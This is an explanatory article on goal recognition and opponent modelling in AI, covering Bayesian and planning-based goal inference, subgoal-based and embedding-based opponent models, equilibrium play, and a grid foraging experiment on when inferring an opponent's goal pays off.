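# Inferring an opponent's goal from its observed behaviour, and when the inference can be relied on

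## What goal recognition is and what it takes as given

Goal recognition is working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its actions. The agent may be a person, a robot, a piece of software or the other player in a game. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied the problem since the late 1970s because many systems have to act on a guess about somebody else's purpose. For example, a dialogue system has to infer what its user wants, and an intrusion detector what an attacker is after.

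Every goal recognition problem involves an actor, whose goal is in question, and an observer, which watches the actor and infers that goal. *What's the Context?*, a 2021 survey by Masters and Vered, uses these terms. The actor's trajectory is the sequence of its states and actions so far, or the part of that sequence that the observer saw.

### Goal, plan, policy, reward

A goal is the state or outcome the actor is trying to bring about. In automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, a goal is a condition that the state of the world must meet. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to be in the upper right corner of a room holding a ball. Any state in which the robot is in that corner and holding the ball meets the condition.

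A grid example makes the related terms easier to tell apart. An actor starts at S at (0,0) and moves one cell at a time, left, right, up or down. Each move has a cost of 1, and there are no obstacles. Its goal is A at (6,0), B at (0,6) or C at (6,6).

```
B . . . . . C
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
S . . . . . A
```

The shortest route to A is six moves right, and the shortest route to B is six moves up. Reaching C takes at least twelve moves, six right and six up in any order, so it has 924 shortest routes.

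Suppose two actors both want to reach C. One walks right along the bottom edge and then climbs, while the other climbs first and then walks right. They have the same goal but different plans, where a plan is the sequence of actions an actor intends to take to reach its goal. The first actor passes over A on its way and the second passes over B, which can make their goal hard to recognise. Unlike a plan, a policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation, including cells the actor will never enter. A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions. An actor that receives 20 for reaching C and loses 1 for each move will go to C, and so will one that receives 100 for reaching it. A reward function can also include preferences that aren't part of the goal, such as a dislike of the middle of the grid that keeps the actor to the edges.

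Intention is the least settled of these words. In ordinary use it implies commitment, so an actor that would be happy to reach any of the three cells forms an intention when it settles on one. The recognition literature rarely makes this distinction. Masters and Vered define goal recognition as determining an agent's "intent", and *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) describes "plan recognition" as the umbrella term for inferring goals, inferring intentions and predicting plans. Masters and Vered object to using "plan recognition" and "goal recognition" interchangeably. An observer that has identified the plan also knows the goal, but an observer that knows the goal may not know the plan. For example, an actor heading for C could take any of 924 optimal routes.

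### Goal recognition as a part of opponent modelling

Goal recognition is part of opponent modelling, the wider task of building models of other agents. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines such a model as a function that takes in some of the history of the interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent. The prediction may concern the agent's next action, its class of behaviour (such as "aggressive"), or its goals and plans. The term "opponent modelling" comes from early work on chess and other competitive games, but researchers also use it when the other agent is a partner.

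Predicting an opponent's actions is different from identifying its goal. A model that only predicts actions, an approach Albrecht and Stone call policy reconstruction, gives a probability for the next move without identifying the goal behind it. An inferred goal often gives a less precise prediction of the next move, because a plan may leave the order of its steps open. In the grid, an observer certain that the goal is C still cannot tell whether the actor will go right or up next.

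### The five inputs

To infer an actor's goal, an observer needs observations of its behaviour, a set of candidate goals, prior probabilities for those goals, a model of the environment and a model of how the actor chooses. The usual formal definition takes a planning problem and replaces its single goal with a set of candidates. Meneguzzi and Pereira write the result as a tuple ⟨Ξ, s₀, 𝒢, Ω⟩, where Ξ is the model of the environment, s₀ the starting state, 𝒢 the set of candidate goals and Ω the sequence of observations. The definition in *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) adds a prior probability distribution over the goals. Neither tuple includes a model of how the actor chooses. That assumption is built into the observer's algorithm, so it is easy to overlook.

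An observer can only infer a goal that is on its list of candidates. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) assumes, as is usual, that the true goal is on the list. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, showed why this assumption is needed. His observer knows of four things people do: go hiking, go hunting, rob a bank and cash a cheque. It sees somebody get a gun, which is a step in both hunting and robbing a bank. It can deduce that one or the other is under way only if it also assumes that its list includes every reason for getting a gun. Kautz pointed out that a probabilistic recogniser implicitly makes the same assumption, because it treats its hypotheses as exhaustive. An observer of the grid that considers only A, B and C will divide all its belief among those three cells even if the actor is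 on its way to (3,6).

The observer learns from the model of the environment which actions are possible, what they change and what they cost. It can then work out what reaching each candidate goal would take, which in the grid is 6, 6 and 12 moves. The model also helps fill gaps in the record. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) describes an intruder who steals data in five steps: scanning a computer, breaking in, gaining full privileges, stealing the data and wiping the traces. If only a break-in and deleted logs are reported, the observer can use the model to infer an unseen scan before the break-in and an unseen clean-up after it.

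To infer a goal from behaviour, the observer must also assume something about how the actor chooses. An actor that has walked from (0,0) to (3,0) can still turn round and go to B, so its three moves are evidence against B only if it prefers short routes. Most recognisers therefore assume that the actor behaves optimally or nearly so. Meneguzzi and Pereira also give a computational reason for this assumption. A goal may have infinitely many plans, padded with irrelevant actions, so a method that generates plans needs some limit on which ones to consider. Some methods need no assumption about optimality because they count how many of a goal's landmarks the actor has already completed. Landmarks are the steps that every plan for the goal must include.

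Prior probabilities are the observer's beliefs about the actor's goal before the actor does anything. For example, more people who get guns go hunting than rob banks. Kautz's logical theory cannot use that fact, and he called the ability to use such facts a major strength of the probabilistic approach. However, Meneguzzi and Pereira found that virtually no approach uses real priors and that researchers instead assume all goals are equally likely. Masters and Vered add that papers often do not make clear whether the observer should update the priors after each observation or keep them fixed, although the two procedures can give different results.

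The last input is the observations, which may be actions, complete states or single facts about a state. They are rarely complete. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, the recogniser receives only some of the actor's actions, in order, and never sees the state of the world. An observer may use these inputs to produce the set of candidate goals that fit what it saw, or a posterior, which is the probability it gives each candidate after seeing the trajectory.

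### From plan libraries to learned recognisers

The sources of these inputs have changed. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented BELIEVER, a psychological theory of how people understand the actions of others. Much of the later work relied on plan libraries, collections of recipes that break each goal into steps. In 1986 Kautz and James Allen defined recognition as finding the smallest set of top-level plans that would explain the observed actions. According to Geib and Goldman, this definition framed almost all later work. In 1993 Eugene Charniak and Goldman recast the problem as Bayesian inference, so that two equally simple explanations could differ in probability.

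Plan libraries are tedious to write, and an actor may follow a plan that isn't in the library. Between 2007 and 2010, three groups independently removed the need for a library by giving the observer a model of the environment and generating plans for each candidate goal on demand. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) presents the version that others have extended most, which keeps a candidate goal if some optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they were observed.

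Some recent systems replace parts of this machinery with learning. *GRAIL* (2026) uses no planner; it learns one policy per candidate goal by imitation, then scores how well each policy explains the trajectory. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) still uses a planner, which it combines with the hierarchical task structure of the old libraries to compute posteriors over goals. Like the earlier systems, both choose from a list of candidate goals that they are given.

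### Whether the actor ignores, helps or misleads the observer

Goal recognition methods also make an assumption about the actor's attitude to the observer. In keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer or ignores it. In intended recognition, the actor knows about the observer and acts to make its goal clear. Kautz credits both terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen, who wanted question-answering systems to recognise their users' unstated plans (*Beyond question answering*, 1982). In adversarial recognition, also called obstructed or deceptive recognition, the actor works against the inference by hiding its actions or suggesting a goal it does not have.

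In the grid, a keyhole actor heading for C takes any of the shortest routes. A helpful actor might move right and then immediately up, because (1,1) is not on any shortest route to A or B. A misleading actor could walk along the bottom edge as if heading for A and turn up only at the corner, which would make its route no longer.

"Adversarial" has a second meaning, which causes some confusion. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* uses "adversary" to mean an actor whose plans or goals oppose the observer's. Such an actor need not be hiding anything. A thief who has not noticed the camera is an adversary in this sense, yet the camera operator is doing keyhole recognition. Reserving "adversarial recognition" for actors that resist the inference is clearer, because a rival's opposition does not by itself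 corrupt the evidence.

The three labels also describe what the observer believes about its relation to the actor, and the observer may be mistaken. Masters and Vered note that researchers on deception call an observer naive if it always assumes it is doing keyhole recognition. Most recognisers are naive by that standard. Of the 16 entries in Meneguzzi and Pereira's table of approaches, 15 assume keyhole recognition. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) still makes this assumption. It lets the observer act to gather information but supposes that the observer does not affect the actor, as when a drone at high altitude watches targets on the ground.

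### Masters and Vered's twenty assumptions

Masters and Vered went through the work of the regular contributors to model-based goal recognition, the branch that generates plans or landmarks from a model of the environment. They identified 20 assumptions that this work frequently makes, often without stating them, and for nearly all of them a default that seems to apply when a paper is silent. These are the ones that matter most for judging an inferred goal:

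| Subject of the assumption | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the agents | keyhole | intended or deceptive |
| Actor's rationality | sensitive to cost, though not always optimal | fully optimal |
| Model of the world | actor and observer share it | each has its own |
| Number of goals | one | several, or a series of sub-goals |
| Goal over time | fixed | changing |
| Priors | equal | unequal |
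| Completeness of the record | some observations missing | complete |
| Accuracy of the record | accurate | noisy |
| Environment | static and deterministic | changing, or subject to chance |
| Observer | competent | fallible |

The default is usually the simplest option, except for missing observations. New methods tend to start from the defaults, and later papers relax them one or two at a time. Some defaults have rarely been relaxed. For example, the only models Masters and Vered found that explicitly handle an actor whose goal changes were by Chris Baker and his colleagues, who first explored the idea in 2005.

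Several standard terms have two meanings. "Partial observability" may mean that each observation reveals only part of a state, or that some observations are missing from the sequence. "Rational" may mean perfectly optimal or merely cost-conscious. In either case, authors usually measure rationality by the observer's costs, so an actor with different costs can look irrational even when it is acting rationally by its own.

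"Noise" is the term most likely to mislead somebody choosing a method. Suppose an actor in the grid is going to A, and the record shows it at (0,1), one cell above the start. The sensor may have made an error and the actor was really at (1,0), or the actor may have stepped up and then had to come back down. Masters and Vered recommend keeping "noise" for the first case, an observation of something that did not happen, and calling the second suboptimal behaviour. The literature has used "noise" for both, so a researcher can believe that a method handles both when it handles only one. A false reading calls for a model of the sensor, while a real detour calls for a looser model of how the actor chooses. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) defines suboptimal and noisy observations separately, and *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* explicitly excludes noisy ones.

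## Whether an agent needs to know its opponent's goal

To infer an opponent's goal, an observer needs a list of candidate goals, a model of the environment and an assumption about how the opponent chooses its actions, and it may be wrong about any of them. If the observer could act just as well without knowing the goal, it would do better not to infer it.

A goal is worth knowing only if it would change what the observer does. Suppose two pieces of food lie at A and B, and the actor will reach whichever one it is heading for before the observer can. The observer earns 1 if it goes to the other piece and 0 if it goes to the same one. If A and B seem equally likely, it earns 0.5 on average. If it knew the goal it would always earn 1, so knowing the goal is worth 0.5. In general:

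```
value of knowing the goal = Σg P(g) · maxa u(a, g)  −  maxa Σg P(g) · u(a, g)
```

Here g is a candidate goal, P(g) is the observer's probability for it, a is a course of action open to the observer, and u(a, g) is what the observer earns from a if the goal is g. The difference is zero when one course of action is best whatever the goal. It is small when the observer loses little by choosing wrongly. If there is more food nearby, so that the observer earns 0.9 even after picking the actor's target, knowing the goal is worth only 0.05.

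Knowing its opponent's goal can help an agent without being necessary, because the agent might do equally well with some other model of the opponent, or with no model at all.

### The argument for goals over actions

The most explicit case for goals comes from Yu, Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*. They work in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions pay, and they object to methods that predict an opponent's next action. Their argument has four premises:

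1. An agent decides better if it knows the opponent's situation several steps ahead.
2. Many action sequences lead to the same goal, so over several steps the goal is easier to predict than the actions.
3. There are few goals, so an agent has less to learn if it conditions its behaviour on the opponent's goal than if it conditions it on the opponent's actions.
4. Different opponents share subgoals (intermediate states on the way to a final goal), so what an agent has learned about a subgoal carries over to opponents it has never met.

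Yu and colleagues illustrate the second premise with an opponent that walks from (0,0) to (2,2). Six different four-step sequences lead to that single goal. The number of shortest routes grows quickly with distance, and the grid in the previous section has 924 to C. A predictor with an independent 90% chance of getting each move right has only a 28% chance of getting all twelve moves to C right.

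An observer that knows the goal still doesn't know which route the actor will take. If the actor picks one of the 924 routes at random, it has a 43% chance of passing through the centre cell (3,3). Knowing the goal is therefore more useful to an observer that wants to reach C first than to one that wants to intercept the actor halfway.

The third premise rests on a count. Yu and colleagues picture the opponent's possible futures as a tree in which it chooses among n actions at each of k steps. An agent that conditions on actions has to learn about every pair of a state and an action, and there are n(nᵏ − 1)/(n − 1) of those. Each goal lies at the end of one branch and is reachable from k states, so an agent that conditions on goals has k|𝒢| pairs to learn about, where |𝒢| is the number of goals. Goals are the cheaper option if

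```
|𝒢|  ≤  (n / k) · (nᵏ − 1) / (n − 1)
```

With four actions and four steps, there are 340 state-action pairs. Using goals instead requires fewer pairs only if there are fewer than 85 possible goals. The tree has 256 end points, and if every one were a possible goal, there would be 1,024 pairs, about three times as many as for actions.

Yu and colleagues tested this in an 11×11 grid with two rewarding cells, where only the first agent to reach a cell received its reward. An oracle gave one learner the opponent's goal (the cell it was heading for) and gave another the opponent's next action. After 100,000 training steps, the learner given the goal had useful values for much more of the grid. After ten million steps, both had sensible values. The experiment shows that a correct goal speeds up learning, but it did not test whether an agent can infer the goal well enough to benefit.

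The fourth premise is compatible with the conclusion of *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022), although they seem to conflict. The survey concluded that plan and goal recognition alone do not generalise, because they are not designed to infer general properties of an opponent's behaviour. A recogniser that outputs only the current goal gives the observer nothing to reuse against the next opponent, but Yu and colleagues train a policy that takes a subgoal as an input, so the agent can apply a practised response when an unfamiliar opponent pursues a familiar subgoal.

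They also concede that a subgoal adds no information to the trajectory it comes from. It puts the same data into a form that is easier to learn from. The argument is therefore about ease of learning, and another compact summary of the trajectory might be just as easy to learn from.

### How OMG chooses and infers subgoals

Yu and colleagues call their method OMG. While the agent is acting, a neural network takes in the trajectory so far and the current state s and outputs a subgoal ĝ, a short vector that encodes some future state. The agent then takes the action a with the highest Q(s, ĝ, a), its estimate of the total future reward from taking a in state s when the opponent's subgoal is ĝ.

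To train this network, OMG needs to be told what the right subgoal was at each step. It gets this by hindsight. After the fact, a selector looks at the next H states that actually occurred and encodes each one. It then picks one using V(s, g), the value that the agent itself expects from state s when the subgoal is g:

```
cooperative games:  choose the future state with the highest V(s, g)
general-sum games:  choose the future state with the lowest V(s, g)
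```

A general-sum game is one in which the players' interests may partly conflict. The first rule makes the agent optimistic about what its opponent is about to do, and the second makes it cautious. The inference network is a conditional variational autoencoder, which outputs a probability distribution over subgoals. Its training objective rewards subgoals from which the network can reconstruct the current state, and penalises distributions that depart from the encoding of the selected state. During play the agent always acts on the inferred subgoal. Early in training that subgoal is unreliable, so OMG often uses the selected one instead when it updates the Q estimates, and gradually phases this substitution out.

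The selector labels as the subgoal whichever upcoming state has the highest or lowest value for the observer, regardless of what the opponent is trying to do. If an opponent heading for food passes through a doorway that the observer needs, the cautious rule may select the moment at which the opponent blocks the doorway. OMG's subgoals therefore need not be goals in the usual sense. Many are also only a short way ahead. In 100 trajectories with H set to 5, the selected state was the next one 35.4% of the time and the fifth one only 2.5% of the time.

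The results were good but narrower than the argument. In a foraging game on an 8×8 grid, OMG scored about the same as methods that predict actions, but it finished in fewer steps because it wasted fewer moves on food the opponent was about to take. In a pursuit game where it hunted alongside two predators it did not control, it outscored the action-predicting methods. Yu and colleagues measured generalisation in a third environment, combat tasks from the video game StarCraft II, where the agent joined teams drawn from 30 policies it had not trained with. The optimistic version beat every baseline on all three maps. On an eight-agent map, it won 90.2% of games with seven teammates from the same algorithm and 70.5% with teammates from different training runs. The cautious version did no better than a learner without an opponent model.

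All the "unseen opponents" in that test were teammates, so it supports the fourth premise for cooperation but is weak evidence about rivals. Yu and colleagues also measured how often the opponent's later trajectory passed through the predicted subgoal state. This hit ratio rose during training but ended at what they describe as a moderate level. They point out that such predictions are hard to verify, partly because the agent's response to a predicted subgoal may change what the opponent does. Still, OMG achieved its returns even though opponents did not reach many of the subgoals it predicted. Its method of choosing subgoals also mattered a good deal, since performance fell when the selector instead picked a random state within the horizon, always the next state, or always the third.

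Modelling subgoals remains one approach among several. The survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) uses OMG as its example of subgoal-based modelling and lists it alongside methods that infer reward functions or policies. Two of the three researchers behind OMG have since worked on a method without subgoals. In *Planning with Quantized Opponent Models*, by Yu, Su and Lu, the agent learns a small set of opponent types and keeps a probability for each.

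### Opponent models that never name a goal

An agent can also summarise its opponent in a policy embedding, a vector that reflects how the opponent behaves but does not specify its goal. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) presents LIAM, which learns such an embedding with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the agent's own observations and actions into a vector. During training, the decoder learns to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions from that vector. After training, the agent discards the decoder and acts on its own observations and the vector, so it no longer needs access to the other agent's observations or actions.

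Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in a cooperative, a competitive and a mixed game, each with ten fixed policies for the other agents. They compared it with an agent that had no opponent model and with one that saw the other agents' full trajectories. In all three games, LIAM's returns were closer to the fully informed agent's. LIAM also did better than an agent that tried to identify which of the ten policies it was facing.

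The information an agent needs can be something other than its opponent's goal. In one cooperative game, LIAM's agent and its partner must each walk to the landmark that matches their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. The agent can see its partner's goal from the start, but has to work out its own by sending messages and watching how the partner reacts. After ten steps, the agent's own colour could be predicted from the embedding with more than 90% accuracy, though no one had designed the embedding to represent colours or goals.

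*TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) replaced LIAM's recurrent encoder with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. Across four environments, its agent matched or beat an "oracle" that received the other agents' observations and actions directly. An agent with less information can beat one with more only if information is not the main constraint. This fits Yu and colleagues' concession that the form of the information is what matters, although the TransAM agent did not represent the information as a goal.

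TransAM's results also cast doubt on the idea that better prediction means better play. Wallace and colleagues found that one rival method predicted the other agents' actions as well as TransAM or better in three of the four environments, yet earned the lowest returns in most of them. In a comparison of TransAM variants, one that predicted 61.7% of actions correctly earned slightly more than one that predicted 72.1% correctly. Three years earlier, Nashed and Zilberstein had warned that opponent modelling assumes a more accurate picture of the opponent yields a better strategy, and that many studies never report results that test this assumption. They recommend measuring how well the whole system performs, and this applies to systems that use goal recognisers too.

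Neither LIAM nor TransAM settles the premise about unfamiliar opponents, because both aim to maximise average return against a fixed set of policies, and the main LIAM results come from the policies it trained with. In the StarCraft tests with new teammates, OMG beat LIAM. However, *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning* (Jing and colleagues, 2024) reports fast adaptation to unseen opponents in competitive games with a method that recognises policies without naming goals. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports adaptation from few interactions with a method that does maintain beliefs about goals. Explicit goals are therefore one way to generalise, but not the only one.

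### Playing an equilibrium instead

In some games an agent can do without any opponent model. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that every finite game of this kind has a value v:

```
maxx miny u(x, y)  =  miny maxx u(x, y)  =  v
```

Here x and y are the players' strategies, which may be random, and u is the first player's expected payoff. If the first player uses a strategy x that achieves the maximum on the left, it earns at least v on average, whatever the opponent does or wants. Such a strategy is part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

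In rock-paper-scissors the value v is 0, and a player secures it by choosing each option with probability 1/3. This strategy does not profit from the opponent's mistakes. It still averages 0 against somebody who always plays rock, while a player who had noticed the habit would win every round. A player who models the opponent can earn more than v, but risks earning less if the model is wrong. There are methods for limiting that loss.

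The guarantee also requires known payoffs, which Nashed and Zilberstein note nobody can write down in many real settings, and a solution that a computer can find. Their usual example is robot soccer, which is a partially observable stochastic game, meaning that several agents act under uncertainty and each sees only part of the state. Small games of this class can be solved exactly, but except in special cases exact solutions take too much computation, and so do many approximate ones. For the two-player zero-sum case, *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) treats the players' simultaneous decisions as sequential to find strategies within a chosen margin ε of optimal.

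Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy may not protect an agent whose opponent follows a different equilibrium. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and each of those is an equilibrium, but they may collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Nashed and Zilberstein give this incompatibility as a reason to model an opponent even where equilibria are known. In this example, though, each driver already knows that the other's goal is to pass safely and only needs to find out which side the other keeps to.

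### A test of when inferring the goal pays

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) uses an experiment to test whether an agent needs to know its opponent's goal. It is a preprint from October 2026 for a conference in May 2027. Two agents compete for food on an 11×11 grid. Each sees only the cells within a radius of 2 (thick fog) or 5 (thin fog) and cannot see through walls. A piece of food is worth 1 to the agent that reaches it first, or 0.5 to each if they arrive together. The dense map has five pieces near the centre, and the sparse map has seven scattered behind walls. The games are symmetric, so each agent's fair share is 2.5 pieces on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse map.

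The learner's opponent model is a transformer that takes the learner's observations as input and outputs a heatmap, which gives the probability that the opponent is heading to each cell. As in OMG, the training labels are assigned in hindsight. If the opponent ate a piece of food, the cell where it ate becomes the label for the steps leading up to it. Unlike OMG's labels, these record where the opponent actually went, regardless of how that affected the learner. Petran and Edelkamp feed the heatmap into the network that chooses the learner's moves, alongside its view of the map. The baseline learner uses the same network without the heatmap.

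Both learners trained only against a greedy forager, which heads for the nearest food it knows of and turns away if it believes the learner is closer. They then also faced two new opponents. One is a simpler forager that picks a piece of food at random and never changes its target. The other is a tracker that sees through the fog, goes to the food nearest the learner if it can get there first, and waits there.

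Petran and Edelkamp trained each configuration with three random seeds. The learners updated their estimates using either one reward at a time, which makes training unstable, or three, which mostly works well. The table shows by how many pieces of food per game the learner with the opponent model beat the baseline on the sparse map. The "blanked" columns show the same difference after Petran and Edelkamp set the heatmap to zero in trained agents.

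| Opponent | Fog | Three-step training | Blanked | One-step training | Blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager (seen in training) | thick | +0.64 ± 0.20 | −0.47 | +0.71 ± 0.08* | +0.28* |
| Greedy forager (seen in training) | thin | +0.41 ± 0.07 | −0.07 | +1.50 ± 0.26 | +0.84 |
| Simple forager (new) | thick | +0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 ± 0.05* | +0.42* |
| Simple forager (new) | thin | +0.52 ± 0.10 | +0.28 | +1.16 ± 0.05 | +0.92 |
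| Tracker (new) | thick | +0.12 ± 0.39 | −0.26 | +0.52 ± 0.13* | +0.52* |
| Tracker (new) | thin | +0.02 ± 0.09 | −0.10 | +1.13 ± 0.27 | +0.87 |

\* Leaves out one baseline run that collapsed in training. The ± figures are standard deviations over seeds.

The largest advantages are in the one-step columns, and inference during play explains less than half of most of them. One-step training often failed for the baseline. On the sparse map in thin fog, all three baseline runs ended with less than half of the fair share, while no run with the opponent model collapsed. Against every opponent, the learner that had trained with the heatmap kept an advantage when the heatmap was removed. This is even clearer on the dense map in thick fog, where the one-step learner's advantage over the baseline against the tracker was +0.48 with the heatmap and +0.44 without it. The opponent model had helped the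 learner to train, but the learner hardly used the heatmap during play.

Three-step training isolates the benefit of knowing the goal during play, because the baseline also learned the game. In thick fog against the greedy forager, blanking the heatmap turned an advantage of 0.64 into a deficit of 0.47 and cut the learner's own score from 3.33 to 2.23. In thin fog the score fell by only 0.48, which is consistent with the learner relying on the heatmap for what it cannot see.

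However, blanking the heatmap overstates the effect. The network was never trained on an empty heatmap, and Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that the drop reflects both lost information and corrupted input. The baseline learner never had a heatmap, so the 0.64 is the cleaner estimate of what the opponent model added in that setting.

The figures for the other two opponents in thick fog are weak. With three seeds, an advantage of +0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.31 might be zero, and Petran and Edelkamp say that such results should count as non-significant. The advantage of +0.52 over the baseline in thin fog is much firmer. The simple forager was new only to the part of the system that chooses moves, because the opponent model's pre-training games had included that type of forager. The result shows that a learner can carry its responses over to a new opponent when the opponent model has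 already been trained on that type.

Once training had gone well, inferring the tracker's goal neither helped nor hurt the learner measurably, with differences of +0.12 ± 0.39 in thick fog and +0.02 ± 0.09 in thin fog. Petran and Edelkamp argue that inferring a forager's goal gives the learner information about the environment that it cannot see, whereas a tracker's goal depends on the learner's own position, which it already knows. The thin-fog result fits this explanation well, but the thick-fog result is too uncertain to support it, since it is also consistent with an advantage as large as the one over the new forager.

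Food density affected the results as the value-of-information formula predicts. On the dense map, an agent that loses a race has another piece close by, and the opponent model added at most 0.23 pieces wherever the baseline trained successfully. A simpler kind of inference could also provide part of the benefit. When both learners kept a map of where they believed the food and the opponent to be, the opponent model's advantage against the greedy forager on the sparse map fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog. These figures are averages over the two training methods.

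Petran and Edelkamp's study leaves two gaps on whether an agent needs to know its opponent's goal. The baseline never saw the history of observations that the heatmap summarises, so, as they say, they cannot tell whether the steadier training came from inferring goals or from receiving a summary of the past. They also did not compare their learner with one that uses a policy embedding, arguing that published methods assume different inputs. LIAM looks like a feasible comparison, since after training it needs only the agent's own observations and actions. Without that comparison, the study shows that inferring a goal can beat having no opponent model, but not whether it beats using an opponent model that doesn't infer goals.

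They also did not compare it with equilibrium play. In preliminary experiments on a version of the game without fog, training by self-play did not converge, so they make no claims about equilibria. If the game were strictly constant-sum, meaning that the payoffs always add up to the same total, an equilibrium player would secure the fair share against either forager. That guarantee does not cover the tracker, both because it sees through the fog and because it leaves food uneaten. When it played, the two agents together collected about 3.5 of the seven pieces.

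### Which games call for a goal

The evidence indicates that in some games an agent does better if it has information about its opponent's goal, in whatever form. No experiment here shows that the agent must represent that goal explicitly. The information helps when opponents choose among a few goals and keep to them for several steps, the goals concern the environment, the agent cannot see enough to react in time, and going for the same target leads to a large loss. Sparse foraging in thick fog meets all of these conditions. So would a search for survivors by two rescue teams without radio contact, since each team wastes its effort if it searches a building the other has chosen.

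Poker does not meet the first condition, because every player wants to win chips and there is no other goal to infer. Players lack information about their opponents' cards and habits, which an equilibrium strategy or a model of the opponent's policy deals with directly. Similarly, a pursuer that always chases the agent has an obvious goal, and the agent would gain more from knowing how fast it is and which way it will come.

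The case for inferring goals is somewhat stronger for partners than for rivals. No equilibrium strategy protects an agent from a partner that follows a different convention, and OMG's best evidence of generalisation comes from unfamiliar teammates. Even with partners, an embedding may carry the same information as an explicit goal. The explicit goal's practical advantage is that people can check it. A designer can compare "heading for C" with where the actor ended up, and can see which candidates the observer never considered.

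## How a goal is computed from a trajectory

Most methods that attach probabilities to goals use Bayes' rule, which states how an observer should revise its beliefs when it sees something new. For a candidate goal g and observed behaviour O:

```
P(g | O)  =  P(O | g) · P(g)  /  Σg′ P(O | g′) · P(g′)
```

P(g) is the prior and P(g | O) is the posterior. P(O | g) is the likelihood, the probability that an actor with goal g would behave as observed. The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to 1, so the result depends on how the goals compare on prior times likelihood. If two candidate goals have equal priors and the behaviour is three times as likely under the first, their posteriors are 0.75 and 0.25. If the second goal's prior were instead three times the first's, both posteriors would be 0.5.

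The likelihood is hard to estimate because an observer rarely has records of how often actors heading for C begin with three moves to the right. The observer can instead assume that actors prefer plans that take less effort, and use a model of the environment to calculate the effort each plan would take.

### From ruling goals out to weighing them

The 2009 method of Ramírez and Geffner applies this assumption strictly, keeping a goal only if some optimal plan for it fits the observations. To test this with a planner, they rewrite the problem so that each observed action leaves a marker, add the markers to the goal and check whether the shortest plan gets longer. In one of their examples, an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", each of which takes at least 14 moves. With the observed moves included, "year" and "yeast" take more than 14 moves but "tray" can still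 be spelled in 14, so the method keeps only "tray".

This method doesn't rank the goals that remain, and one wasted move can eliminate all of them. In the grid from the first section, an actor might step right, step back and then walk straight to C. No shortest route to any of the three candidates includes those first two moves, so the method rules out all of them, including C.

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the strict test with a likelihood. Their method calls a planner twice for each goal. The first call finds c(g, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order. The second finds c(g, ¬O), the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The cost difference is

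```
Δ  =  c(g, O) − c(g, ¬O)
```

They assume that the probability of each kind of plan falls exponentially with its cost:

```
P(O | g)   =  α · exp(−β · c(g, O))
P(¬O | g)  =  α · exp(−β · c(g, ¬O))
```

The actor's plan either includes the observed actions or doesn't, so α must make the two probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the first gives

```
P(O | g)  =  1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))
```

The rationality parameter β is a positive number that sets how strongly the observer expects the actor to prefer lower-cost plans. If β is close to 0, costs hardly affect the likelihood, so the posterior stays close to the prior. If β is large, a small detour is strong evidence against a goal. When Δ is 0, the likelihood is 1/2, whatever β is.

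Δ can also be negative, when avoiding the observed actions would lengthen the actor's route. Suppose an actor's first move is up, and three goals lie above it: one to the left, one straight ahead and one to the right. Moving up is on a shortest route to all three. But an actor heading for the left or right goal could have moved sideways first without lengthening its route, whereas one heading for the middle goal could not. The first move therefore favours the middle goal, although the 2009 method would keep all three.

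A larger example shows that the method can handle an inefficient actor. The actor starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11×11 grid with six possible goals, A to F. It goes to E by a route that is not the shortest to any of them, so the 2009 method would reject all six. After six steps, Δ is about 3.2 for A and 0.8 for C, so C is more probable than A. By the eleventh step, E is clearly the most probable goal.

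Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains, including block stacking, parcel delivery and network intrusion. With a planner that finds optimal plans, the true goal always ranked first, sometimes tied with others, once the observer had seen at least half of the actor's actions. When the observer had seen only 10% of the actions in the block-stacking problems, an average of six of the 20 possible goals tied for first.

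Optimal planning was also slow, taking roughly 20 to 35 minutes for each block-stacking problem. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but it often got the costs wrong. With this planner, the true word never ranked first when 10% of the actions had been observed, and it ranked first only 73% of the time when all of them had. A poor estimate of a plan's cost can therefore lead the observer to infer the wrong goal even when its assumptions about the actor are right.

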